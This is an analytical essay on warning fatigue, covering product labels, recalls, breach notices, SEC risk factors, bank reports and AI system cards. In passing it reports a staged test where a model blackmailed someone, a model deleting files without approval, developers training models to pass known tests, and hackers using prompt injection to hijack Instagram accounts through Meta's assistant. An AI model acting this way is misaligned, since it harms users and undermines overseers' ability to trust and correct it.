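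Critics complain that the warnings appear in so many places that they no longer help anyone tell a dangerous product from a harmless one. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products, 20 of which pose a serious risk. If the shop puts a warning on those 20 and on 30 others, a labelled product has a 40% chance of being seriously risky. If it labels 480 others instead of 30, the chance is only 4%, not much higher than the 2% for a product picked at random. Businesses have a reason to add unnecessary warnings, because a missing warning can lead to a lawsuit and an extra one costs very little.

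A customer who ignores the labels in the second shop may have learned that they carry little information. That is reasonable for the labels as a group, but it leaves the customer unprotected against the 20 products that matter. The problem would exist even if every label were accurate and nobody got used to them. A separate label for the most serious risks might solve it, but redesigning the existing label wouldn't.

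It is harder to establish whether the warnings have dulled Californians' response to serious hazards. The best available comparison concerns alcohol, because Proposition 65 also requires signs about the risks of drinking. *Awareness of Alcohol and Cancer Risk and the California Proposition 65 Warning* uses national surveys from 2017, 2019 and 2020, with more than 12,000 respondents in total. After statistical adjustment, 41.6% of Californians knew that alcohol is linked to cancer, compared with 34.1% of people in other states.

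California's alcohol warning signs may have taught some people about health risks, although Californians could know more about health for other reasons. In 2018, the state added a website link to the signs and enforced them more strictly, and the change received some press coverage. The researchers found no evidence that this improved Californians' knowledge relative to the rest of the country, and knowledge declined over the survey years. Because the signs name one familiar product, the study provides little evidence about vaguer warnings on other products.

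Defenders of the law reply that its main effect is on manufacturers. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* lists changes that the Proposition 65 website credits to the law:

- most correction fluids no longer contain trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer and birth defects;
- reformulated paint strippers no longer contain methylene chloride, which has killed people by asphyxiation and is linked to cancer;
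- glazes on ceramic tableware contain less lead;
- most nail polishes no longer contain toluene, which particularly benefits the salon workers who handle them every day.

A consumer who had learned to ignore every Proposition 65 warning would still have benefited from all four changes. But the list comes from the state that runs the law, and it leaves out manufacturers that kept the chemical and added a label. Some manufacturers on the list might have changed their products anyway because of federal rules or other kinds of lawsuits.

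### What "recall fatigue" means

Charlebois, Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *A Review of Food Recalls in Canada*, define *recall fatigue* as apathy toward food safety that develops when consumers receive too much information about recalls. They add that *optimistic bias*, consumers' belief that other people are at risk but they are not, contributes to this fatigue.

The phrase "recall fatigue" was in use by 2007, when shops were slow to remove canned chili that might have contained botulism. Robert Brackett, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration, suggested that consumers had recall fatigue after a year of recalls that included spinach, peanut butter and pet food. barfblog's *Recall fatigue?* (2010) quotes his explanation that people who aren't getting sick think "it's not going to happen to me". That describes optimistic bias, or perhaps the cry-wolf effect, since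 someone could feel that way about the first recall they ever heard of.

Food Safety News' *Complacency, Not Fatigue, the Only Real Recall Danger* (2012) doubts that recall fatigue exists. A recall consultant had blamed it on the 176 food recalls in the last three months of 2011. The number fell by 19% the next quarter, and the article sarcastically suggests that this drop must have cured the fatigue.

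In a 2008 national telephone survey, most Americans considered food recalls important, believed they saved lives, and reported paying attention to them (Hallman, Cuite and Hooker, 2009, *Consumer responses to food recalls*). But only about 60% had ever looked for recalled food at home, and many thought recalls were relevant to other people.

People who follow recalls and tell others about them are better described as doubting that recalls apply to them than as apathetic. The survey suggests a reason for this doubt. Only 10% of respondents had ever found a recalled product, or about one in six of those who had looked. Most searches therefore turn up nothing, which gives people a reason not to look next time. Hallman and colleagues call the doubt an "illusion of invulnerability", which is fair for the more than one in ten who had eaten food they thought was under recall, but less so for someone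 who has never bought the recalled brand.

Nearly three-quarters of respondents would have liked their grocery receipts to list recalls of products they had bought. Just under 40% were interested in government email alerts, which 6% already used. People evidently preferred notices about their own purchases to a larger number of general ones.

### Correction rates for consumer goods and cars

A *correction rate* is the share of recalled products that someone repairs, replaces, returns or otherwise makes safe. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) examined 865 closed cases from 2014 to 2016 for a workshop and found an overall rate of 65% (Williams, 2018, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*). That figure includes products that manufacturers, distributors and shops still had in stock. The rate among consumers was only about 6%, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document that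 cites the same workshop.

The overall correction rate for recalled products can be 65% even if consumers correct only 6% of the products that left the companies' stock. This would happen if 63% of the recalled products had never left that stock and the companies corrected all of them. A regulator who looked only at the overall rate would learn little about how the public responded.

The committee's document also shows that consumers acted on about 4% of recalled products that cost less than $20 and 32% of those that cost $10,000 or more. Repetition can't easily explain that difference, because the same people buy both. Claiming a refund on a cheap product is often not worth the trouble. Some owners will have thrown the product away, which removes the danger but may not be counted in the correction rate.

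Estimates for recalled children's products are higher but rely on incomplete data. The nonprofit Kids in Danger found that 22% had been returned, replaced or repaired, according to 6abc's *Nonprofit dedicated to protecting children releases report on recall effectiveness*. The group could use only 36% of companies' monthly progress reports because the rest lacked enough information.

The data on car recalls are much better. *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, covers 3,297 recalls between 2010 and 2022. Major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the vehicles after five quarters. The annual rate was lowest in 2015, at 52%, and highest in 2022, at 69%, so owners as a group didn't become steadily less responsive. However, the recalls differed from year to year, and the 2015 figure partly reflects huge recalls of old cars.

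The agency tested how well 13 factors predicted the rate. The three strongest predictors were the manufacturer, the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, and how long owners waited for a repair to become available.

| Recalls | Vehicles repaired |
|---|---|
| Oldest vehicle up to 3 years old | 84% |
| Oldest vehicle 4 to 9 years old | 63% |
| Oldest vehicle 10 or more years old | 34% |
| Repair available within 60 days | about 67% |
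| Repair available only after a year | about 45% |

Owners of new cars visit dealers regularly, and dealers know how to contact them. Fatigue could explain part of the effect of a car's age, since someone who has kept a car for ten years may have received several recall letters about it. NHTSA has no data on how many earlier notices each owner received, so it can't use its model to test that.

GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, reaches similar conclusions from a review of research and interviews with 27 organizations. Convenience was cited most often as a factor in whether owners get a repair. Other factors included how dangerous the defect seems, whether owners know about the recall, and whether parts are available. GAO lists nine factors in all, and fatigue from repeated notices isn't one of them. GAO does mention apathy, but attributes it to long waits for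 parts. An owner who responds to the first letter and learns that no repair is available has good reason to take the second less seriously.

The largest US recall in this period involved air bags made by Takata, which have killed 27 people and injured more than 400 in the United States. At nearly every major manufacturer, the repair rate after five quarters was lower for Takata air bags than for other recalls. At Mercedes-Benz it was 12%, compared with 70% for other recalls. Manufacturers then contacted owners at least monthly, by phone, email, post and social media, and offered loan cars and repairs at home. The repair rate eventually reached almost 80%.

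Dozens of messages evidently didn't stop owners from responding, but a rising total can hide a falling response to each message. Suppose that every notice persuades 5% of the owners who still need the repair. After 30 notices, the share who have had it will be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Suppose owners tire of the notices, so that each is 3% less persuasive than the one before. The thirtieth would persuade only about 2% of the remaining owners, but all thirty together would still persuade about 64% of owners. Stopping the notices early would therefore be a mistake even though fatigue was real. The loan cars and home repairs make it even harder to tell how much the messages themselves achieved.

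Owners' responses also depend on who sends the notice. Four of the eight manufacturers GAO interviewed believed owners paid more attention to notices from third parties, such as state motor vehicle departments, and one reported that its repair rates rose by 150% to 350% after those departments began sending notices. The manufacturers' own letters may have looked like advertising. If owners had become habituated to recalls in general, they would be expected to respond weakly no matter who sent the letter.

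More recent figures don't suggest growing fatigue either. Reynolds (2026), in *Recalls Hit 28 Million Vehicles In 2025*, reports that the number of recalls and the repair rate both rose in 2025. The analysis comes from Recall Masters, a company that sells recall services. Wireless software updates may explain part of the rise in the repair rate. NHTSA officials told GAO that more and more recalls need only such an update, and that these recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do so little.

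### Sales after the 2007 toy recalls

Sales figures can show that consumers responded to a recall even when nobody returns the product. In 2007 the CPSC announced many more recalls of toys and other children's products than in previous years, often because the paint contained too much lead. NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* puts the increase at 80% over 2006. If repeated recalls had made parents indifferent, sales should have stayed steady.

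Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found that when a manufacturer recalled a toy, its sales of that type of toy fell relative to its sales in other categories. Large losses also spread to manufacturers that had recalled nothing. But a manufacturer's recall of one type of toy did not further reduce sales of its dissimilar toys.

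Parents also became wary of toy manufacturers that had no recalls. This is the opposite of recall fatigue, but it isn't recalibration either, because in signal detection terms their false-alarm rate rose. They may have had good reason, since nearly all of the recalled toys came from China and a parent in a shop couldn't check the paint on other toys made there.

The result doesn't show how parents would have responded to a fourth or fifth year of such news. It's also easier for a worried parent to buy a book instead of a toy than to return a toy. The contrast between this result and the 6% correction rate suggests that many people who fail to act on a recall notice have read it and care.

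### Notices of data breaches

When criminals steal personal data from a company, the law often requires the company to tell the people affected. *Breach fatigue* is the idea that people who receive many such notices stop protecting themselves. *Combating breach fatigue* (2018), by Rui Chen, describes consumers who no longer strengthen their passwords or check their credit files because breaches have become normal. Chen and colleagues had studied the public's response to a 2015 breach at the US government's personnel office, which affected 21.5 million people.

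In surveys, most people report doing something after a breach notice, though often not enough. Zorabedian (2019), writing on an IBM blog, describes a survey by the research organization RAND in which 51% of respondents had changed a password or PIN, 4% had started using a password manager, and 22% had done nothing. In a later survey of 1,050 adults, described in NetSec.News' *Survey Reveals Worrying Lack of Action by Consumers*, 48% had changed only the password for the affected account, 22% had changed all their passwords, and 16% had done nothing.

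The 48% responded to the notice but left themselves exposed if they had used the same password elsewhere. They seem more likely to have misunderstood the danger than to have been indifferent to it.

Part of the problem is how breach notices are written. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 of these notices and found that they were long and required advanced reading skills, and that many companies played down or obscured the risk. Someone receiving such a letter for the first time might well put it aside because it overwhelms or falsely reassures them, not because they are fatigued.

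It remains unclear whether earlier breach notices weaken the response to later ones. In a survey by the consumer website All About Cookies, published as *Data Breaches Are on the Rise*, half of respondents felt "desensitized" to the idea of their data being exposed, but 46% still checked whether a breach had affected them. Respondents had received an average of 2.4 notices in the past year. The survey collected people's descriptions of themselves at one point in time and did not compare what they did after earlier and later notices.

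*Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who study customers' reactions, describes that comparison as still in progress. In their completed study, a third of customers had returned to a company after a breach without changing their passwords. The researchers suggest *privacy fatigue*, the belief that trying to keep data secure is futile, as an explanation. Someone could form that belief after one very large breach, without repeated ones.

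A good study would have to account for precautions people had already taken. Someone who freezes their credit file after one notice has less to do after the next, and a researcher who counted new precautions would mistake that person for someone desensitized. The study would also have to distinguish between kinds of stolen data. In *Now I'm a bit angry*, Mayer and Zou collected 792 responses from 413 people about specific breaches that had exposed their email addresses and other information. Researchers could repeat that survey as new breaches occurred to see whether people had stopped responding only to stolen email addresses, which might be sensible, or to stolen bank details as well.

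### Acting on an AI disclosure

People respond much more to recalls and breach notices that clearly concern them and offer an easy remedy. Most findings in a system card give the public nothing to do, so a weak response to even the first system card ever published would be unsurprising.

In many AI products, the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can fix it without users doing anything, much as carmakers repair some cars by wireless update. Anthropic did this when it changed a criticized safeguard two days after releasing Fable 5. For defects of this kind, public attention matters mainly because it puts pressure on the developer.

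Downloaded models are like recalled toys that are already in people's homes. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it may not know who has the old one and can't make them replace it. The effect of a disclosure would depend on how users respond, and experience with recalls suggests that a general announcement would reach few of them. Williams reports that recalls have been most effective when companies notify customers directly.

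Some findings about hosted models also give particular customers a reason to act. If a model sometimes deletes files without approval, a company that gives it access to important files could withdraw that access. A short message telling those companies which setting to change would probably prompt more of them to act than a paragraph deep in a system card. It would also make desensitization easier to measure, because the developer could count how many customers changed the setting after each notice.

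### Disclosure that changes the company

Food labels provide some of the best evidence that companies respond to disclosure rules. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviews 26 articles on whether manufacturers changed their recipes after labels appeared on the front of packs. All but one of the articles on labels that interpret nutrition figures, for example with traffic-light colours, found some effect. The two on labels that only state the figures found none.

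Mexico requires warnings on the front of packs. *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods* found that manufacturers there reduced the nutrients that trigger a warning. The researchers regard this as progress whatever consumers do, but they say manufacturers may have added new sweeteners or other additives instead. A company trying to avoid a label has a reason to remove whatever triggers it, which doesn't always make the product healthier.

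California's cosmetics law, which took effect in 2007, required manufacturers to report potentially hazardous ingredients to the state, which would then alert consumers. Washam (2006), in *Legislation*, reports that consumer advocates expected companies to remove suspect ingredients to avoid bad publicity. They made this prediction before the law took effect, so it isn't evidence that companies removed the ingredients.

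An AI developer that expects to publish its test results might likewise fix a problem before release, even if only a dozen outsiders end up reading them. Anthropic changed the Fable 5 safeguard after publication, but that case shows that a few critical readers can be enough to prompt a change.

The analogy with product warnings is weaker because AI disclosures are harder to check. Anyone with a laboratory can test paint for methylene chloride, even if the manufacturer doesn't. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, and outsiders often can't repeat them on an unreleased model. The easiest way to avoid an embarrassing finding may be to test less, describe the result more mildly or, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, publish no system card. A developer could also train a model to pass one well-known test, much as a food company might replace sugar with an ingredient the label doesn't count.

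Rules about what developers must test and publish would reduce those temptations. California's SB 53 creates only part of this incentive, because it keeps incident reports confidential and the state's annual summary will be anonymous. A developer that reports an incident may face questions from officials but risks little embarrassment with customers. Confidentiality may encourage honest reporting, but it also removes the publicity that gives companies a reason to change their products.

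Disclosures such as product warnings and AI system cards can keep working for a while after the public loses interest, but not if everyone stops responding to them. Lawsuits help to enforce Proposition 65 whether or not shoppers read the warnings. System cards depend more on responses from journalists, business customers and specialists. If a developer learned over several releases that none of these groups reacted to bad results, it would have less reason to fix the problems it found next.

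## Risk factors in company annual reports

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish a list each year of what could go wrong with their business. The list resembles a system card in that the organization at risk writes it, the text is long and repeats much of last year's, and the people who read it closely are mostly professionals. Because share prices reflect how those professionals respond, their response is much easier to study than the response to system cards.

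Investors reacted to risk factor lists in the first years after they became compulsory, but much less after the 2008 financial crisis. Part of that decline was reasonable, because the lists had become less informative. But investors have also overlooked important news when a company added it to familiar text.

### Why companies list so many risks

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, began requiring a "Risk Factors" section in annual reports. Previously, companies had needed one only when they offered securities for sale. Under the new rule, they had to disclose the most significant factors that made the company risky, but not the probability or likely cost of any of them.

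Companies have good reasons to list as many risks as possible. Investors may sue a company that failed to mention a risk before it caused a loss, while an unnecessary warning costs almost nothing. Californian shops are full of Proposition 65 labels for the same reason. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that the list may also give a company legal protection if its forecasts prove wrong. Vague wording doesn't seem to endanger that protection. According to the legal news site Mondaq, Cazier, McMullin and Treu found that judges and the SEC were less likely to criticize risk factors as inadequate if they were boilerplate.

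Risk factors can be absurd. In 2009 the gunmaker Remington Arms warned investors that "weather and other Acts of God" might destroy the goods in its warehouses. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) gives that example and quotes an analyst who thought risk factors were "almost meant not to be read". It also cites earlier research showing that companies rarely remove a risk once they have listed it. Between 2005 and 2008, the average risk factor section had 4,902 words and made up about a tenth of the annual report.

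### Evidence that the lists carry information

Evidence from 9,076 annual reports from 2005 to 2008 suggests that risk factor sections at least partly reflect companies' actual risks and are not pure boilerplate. Campbell and colleagues found that nine of 13 company characteristics linked to risk, such as debt and share price volatility, were associated with how much a company wrote in the section. Companies with more debt also gave more of the section to financial risks.

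Investors also seemed to use the information. When a company's list was longer than its circumstances and previous report would predict, its shares tended to do worse in the days around publication. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the disclosures were useful on average, though they accept that more specific ones might be even more useful.

In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific the wording was in 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. Their software counted names of people, places and organizations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money, then divided the total by the number of words. A company that names Microsoft as its main supplier scores higher than one that says it relies on "one supplier".

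Share prices moved slightly more when companies published more specific reports. A report one standard deviation more specific than another added 0.08 percentage points to the price movement over three days, when the average movement was about 4%. Hope and colleagues also compared companies' 2006 wording with their price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that the companies writing specific reports simply had more volatile share prices.

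Specific wording may matter more to analysts. Morgan Stanley analysts estimate what a share will be worth if things go well and if they go badly. A wide gap should mean the price is more likely to end up far from the main forecast. In 627 cases, the gap was a reliable predictor for companies with the most specific risk factors but not for those with the least specific ones. Companies chose their own wording, so other differences between them might explain part of this result.

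In experiments described in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, specific wording about a risk's consequences made people less willing to invest, but specific wording about its causes made them more willing. A precise account of why an AI model misbehaved might similarly reassure readers, even if the developer hadn't fixed the problem.

### The decline after the financial crisis

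Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, compared market reactions before and after the financial crisis. Share, option and bond prices all responded to unexpected risk disclosures from 2006 to 2008, but the responses were significantly weaker from 2009 to 2014.

The decline in investors' response looks like desensitization, and it looks worse because the decline came from risks that companies were listing for the first time. Simple habituation should mostly weaken the response to text that investors have seen before.

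But the disclosures had also changed. Beatty and colleagues found that after the crisis, a company's risk factors were also less closely linked to its later risk of bankruptcy, as measured by a standard score based on its accounts. Investors were therefore partly right to give new risk factors less weight. The comparison can't show whether they still responded to the few that mattered most.

Warnings about cyberattacks went through a similar change. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that, at first, companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began listing the risk whether or not they were especially exposed, and the link weakened.

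Boilerplate makes serious and minor warnings read alike, so even an alert newcomer can't tell them apart. In signal detection terms, it lowers d′ (how well a reader can distinguish the two), whereas desensitization raises the reader's threshold for reacting. Only better writing would help the newcomer, though a break from reading might help someone who is desensitized.

### News hidden in repeated text

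Investors' weak response looks less reasonable in Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*. They took US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 and measured how much each differed from the same company's report a year earlier. One of their four measures, *cosine similarity*, turns each text into a list of word counts, A and B, and calculates

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

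The top line multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. The bottom line adjusts for length, so two texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" have five words in common, and their similarity is

5 / (√5 × √6) ≈ 0.91

"We expect weakness in sales" has only two words in common with the first sentence and scores 2 / (√5 × √5) = 0.40.

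Cohen and colleagues then calculated the returns from buying shares in the fifth of companies whose reports had changed least and betting against the fifth whose reports had changed most. This strategy would have earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month more than standard models of share returns predict. When they compared only the Risk Factors sections, the figure was 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.5% to 3.2% a month.

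Most of the changes (86%) were negative in tone. Yet share prices did not react significantly when the reports came out, and fell over the following months as the bad news emerged in other ways. Investors lost money by ignoring the changes, so the changes did contain useful information.

The medical company Baxter is their main example. Its report for 2008 mentioned possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. In the next report, published in February 2010, these became "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The company also mentioned recalls 50% more often than the year before. Its share price hardly moved for two months. Then the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening their rules for such pumps, and soon afterwards that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares lost more than 20% of their value in the two weeks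 around those articles.

Investors had missed a few words in a report that looked much like the previous one. They still cared about recalls, so they hadn't become desensitized to the danger. The average annual report in the sample had 44,430 words, about three hours of reading at 250 words a minute, and reports had grown roughly sixfold in 20 years.

Two further findings support this explanation. Cohen and colleagues obtained the SEC's records of who had downloaded which reports. When more investors had downloaded both the current report and the previous one, the price reacted more at publication and drifted less afterwards. Investors also handled changes better when the report included explicit comparisons, with phrases such as "compared to last year". Companies nearly always print last year's figures beside this year's in financial tables, but they don't do this for the text.

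Quarterly reports offer another test, because companies use them to update the risks in their annual report and a reader doesn't have to search 40,000 words for the new item. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* finds that shares of companies that published such updates did significantly worse around publication than shares of companies that didn't. Some investors also notice changes in annual lists. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* finds that larger changes to individual risk factors went with less uncertainty about a company's risk, judging by a measure based on option prices.

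These results are consistent with the decline that Beatty and colleagues found. A typical new risk factor may have become less informative while a substantial rewrite still meant trouble. Investors who had learned to skim would then be right to skim most of the text, but not the parts that had changed.

Changes in system cards are also hard to spot. Anthropic changed its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", a smaller edit than Baxter's, and an unannounced change to a developer's safety framework would be even harder to notice. Readers would probably catch more of these changes if developers printed the old wording beside the new.

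### The SEC's attempt to improve the lists

In 2020 the SEC changed its rules to make risk factors shorter and less generic. Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog, describes the main changes:

- a company whose section runs to more than 15 pages must add a summary;
- the company must list "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, in place of the "most significant" ones;
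- it must group the risks under relevant headings;
- generic risks go at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

The last rule was meant to embarrass companies out of using boilerplate, but a third of them had used the "General Risk Factors" heading in each of the three most recent reporting seasons, according to Ervine (2023). Researchers from Deloitte and the University of Southern California found that the new rules had largely failed at the biggest companies. They also found a sharp rise in risk factors about climate change, which probably made the sections longer, according to Mondaq (2023).

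The headings should still help readers skip the generic material. But the SEC didn't require companies to mark changes from the previous year, which investors seem most likely to miss. Changes can also be easy to miss in a summary if the company repeats it every year with one phrase altered.

### AI incidents and company filings

In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues published the most direct test of how company filings reflect AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after it. AI models did most of the classifying, and their labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

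| When the company disclosed that kind of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The 44.5% figure rests on a lenient standard, because a very general sentence could count as disclosure. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" was counted as disclosing the risk of the false answers its Bing chatbot later gave. In a sample of 94 incidents from the first row, almost half of the matches relied on sentences this general. Tesla's disclosures were more specific, and it had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta.

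Companies seldom changed the substance of their warnings after an incident. In 378 of the 845 cases in the first row, they left the passage unchanged, and in another 368 they reworded it without adding anything about that kind of risk. Only 23 incidents led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved. Companies themselves reported 33 of all 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

This doesn't show that the companies had become indifferent to incidents. The law requires them to disclose what matters to investors, and a misleading image in Google's search results is unlikely to affect the value of a company as large as Alphabet. The same standard helps explain why companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, which are unlikely to lead to lawsuits against them.

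However, readers saw nearly the same text whether or not something had gone wrong. An investor could reasonably have made a habit of skipping the AI paragraphs, because they contained very little news about incidents.

AI warnings have nevertheless become much more common. At the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 13% of companies with a current filing disclosed any harm from AI. The share reached 46% by the end of 2024 and 57% in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' own experience explains little of this increase. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a new kind of AI risk. Only 6% followed a similar incident at that company within the previous year. More than a quarter of the 972 cases came in the first three months of 2024, the first annual reporting season to begin after ChatGPT had been available for a full year.

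If most companies list AI risks because everyone else does, the warnings may become useless, as those about cyberattacks did, though they may not have yet. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. This weaker reaction can mean that the disclosure worked, rather than that it desensitized investors. Investors who took the warning seriously would already have lowered the price they were willing to pay, and would have had less reason to sell when the incident came.

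### Risks that have already happened

Risk factors mostly describe what "may" or "could" happen. That wording misleads readers when the event has already occurred, because they will assume it hasn't. The SEC has brought cases over this against Altaba (formerly Yahoo), Facebook and the publisher Pearson. Altaba paid $35 million to settle over a huge data breach, and Facebook paid $100 million over the misuse of its users' data.

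American courts disagree about when investors can sue a company for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed such claims against Facebook to go ahead, but other appeals courts take a narrower view, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without settling the question. Investors generally can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. A company may therefore be less likely to face a private lawsuit if it leaves out such a risk than if it describes it as hypothetical.

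Meta's filings show how little a company may disclose without necessarily breaking any rule. In January 2026, Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". In April, hackers talked its AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Meta revised the relevant passages in its next report but added nothing about that type of risk. Tesla was more open in 2021, when it told investors that people had already died or been hurt in accidents involving its cars and that it expected more such accidents.

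System cards are better than most annual reports in this respect, since developers use them to report what a model did in tests, often with figures. But developers that sell shares to the public also have to write risk factors. Anthropic's filing for its share sale described blackmail as a risk that future models might pose. This differs from Facebook's case, because the blackmail of 2025 happened only in a staged test. If a model ever blackmailed a real person, Anthropic would have to revise the risk factor to say that it had happened, and investors would have to notice the new wording.

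## Suspicious-activity reports from banks

American banks have much the same reason to over-report suspicious transactions to the government as companies have to over-report their risk factors. Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year. An office that receives too many reports can miss the serious ones even if its staff are alert and believe what they read.

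Unlike banks, which report on their customers, AI developers report on themselves. This gives them different incentives, so officials are currently more likely to receive too few reports about AI than too many.

### What banks must report

Banks file suspicious-activity reports, or SARs, with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. A bank must file one on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the customer is, for example, trying to evade the reporting rules, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*. Banks must also file a currency transaction report on most cash deposits above $10,000, which requires no judgement.

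Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that the government fines banks for failing to report transactions that turn out to be suspicious, but not for reporting innocent ones. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million in one such case. A needless report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, and it may harm the customer more than the bank. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

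Filing a report can also protect a bank that goes ahead with a suspicious transaction. According to BuzzFeed News, experts regard this as a loophole, because the bank can report a payment, process it and keep the profit with little risk of prosecution.

*Defensive reporting* means that a bank files a report to protect itself rather than because the transaction is suspicious. In 2005 FinCEN worried that banks were increasingly filing reports for this reason, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

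### Takáts's model

The economist Takáts built a model to show how this can destroy the information in the reports. A bank checks a transaction and gets a high or low signal, which is sometimes wrong, of whether it is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction, but it can't say in the report how suspicious the transaction looked. The authority decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank filed a report. It has no fixed limit on investigations, but each one costs more the more thorough it is. If the authority proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

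Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 transactions involve laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank will get a high signal for 45 of those 50 and for 95 of the 950 legal transactions. If it reports only high signals, it will file 140 reports, of which 32% concern laundering. Of the 860 transactions with a low signal, only five, or 0.58%, involve laundering.

The bank will report a low-signal transaction too if the fine it expects to avoid is larger than the cost of filing:

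fine × chance that the authority uncovers the truth × chance of laundering > cost of a report

If a report costs $100 and the authority uncovers the truth about 1% of unreported transactions, this happens once the fine exceeds

$100 / (0.01 × 0.0058) ≈ $1.7 million

Above that level, the bank reports every transaction. In the model, the authority's best response is to investigate each transaction in proportion to the chance that it is laundering, which gives the following results.

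| What the bank reports | Reports | Transactions the authority gets to the bottom of | Laundering cases it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only high signals | 140 | 86 | 25 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 86 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 86 | 4 |

If banks report every transaction, their reports are as useless as no reports at all. Takáts calls this "crying wolf", but it differs from the cry-wolf effect because the authority believes exactly what the reports justify.

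Fines can also be too low. If checking a transaction costs the bank $10, a fine below about $53,000 won't reliably persuade it to check. As fines increase, prosecutions therefore first rise and then fall. Takáts calls this an "information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates can reduce tax revenue.

Takáts proposes that the government could lower the fines, promise banks with a good reporting record a period without fines, or charge a fee for each report. It could return the fees to the industry as a whole so that banks wouldn't be poorer on average. The fee matters most when filing is very cheap. If software cut the cost of a report in the example to less than about $1.30, no fine would work by itself, because any fine large enough to make the bank check transactions would also make it report them all.

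A less intuitive result is that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The authority will then investigate more on its own initiative, so a bank is more likely to get caught and a smaller fine provides the same pressure. On this view, raising fines after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was an understandable mistake.

American figures from the period fit the model. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more reports every year, but money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Takáts cites estimates that the amount of laundering was stable. But these figures cover only one country over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

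Evidence from Italy, by contrast, suggests that more pressure to report doesn't always produce just low-quality reports, at least where banks had been reporting too little. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential data to study what banks did after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then took action against them, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones.

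### How extra reports hide serious ones

Suppose an office can examine only ten reports, which it chooses at random. If defensive reporting raises the total from 100 to 400, the chance that the office examines any given report falls from 10% to 2.5%.

| Reports received | Serious ones | Chance that the office examines any given report | Serious reports found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10% | 10 × 4/100 = 0.4 |
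| 400 | 5 | 2.5% | 10 × 5/400 = 0.125 |

The extra 300 reports included one more serious case, yet the office now finds less than a third as many serious cases as before. It would have to examine 32 reports to find as many as it used to.

Examiners in this example react to every serious report that reaches their desks, but a researcher who saw the office's hit rate fall from 10% to 2.5% might conclude that they had become desensitized. Hiring more examiners would help, whereas rewording the reports or giving the staff a rest would not.

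Better selection would also help, but it would have to be very good. A filter that discarded nine reports in ten, but never a serious one, would cut the original 100 to ten, and the office would find all four serious cases. It would cut the 400 to 40, and the office would find an average of 1.25 serious cases. The extra 300 would do no harm only if the office could pick out the ten most serious reports every time.

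### How many reports anyone uses

The number of SARs has grown steadily, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

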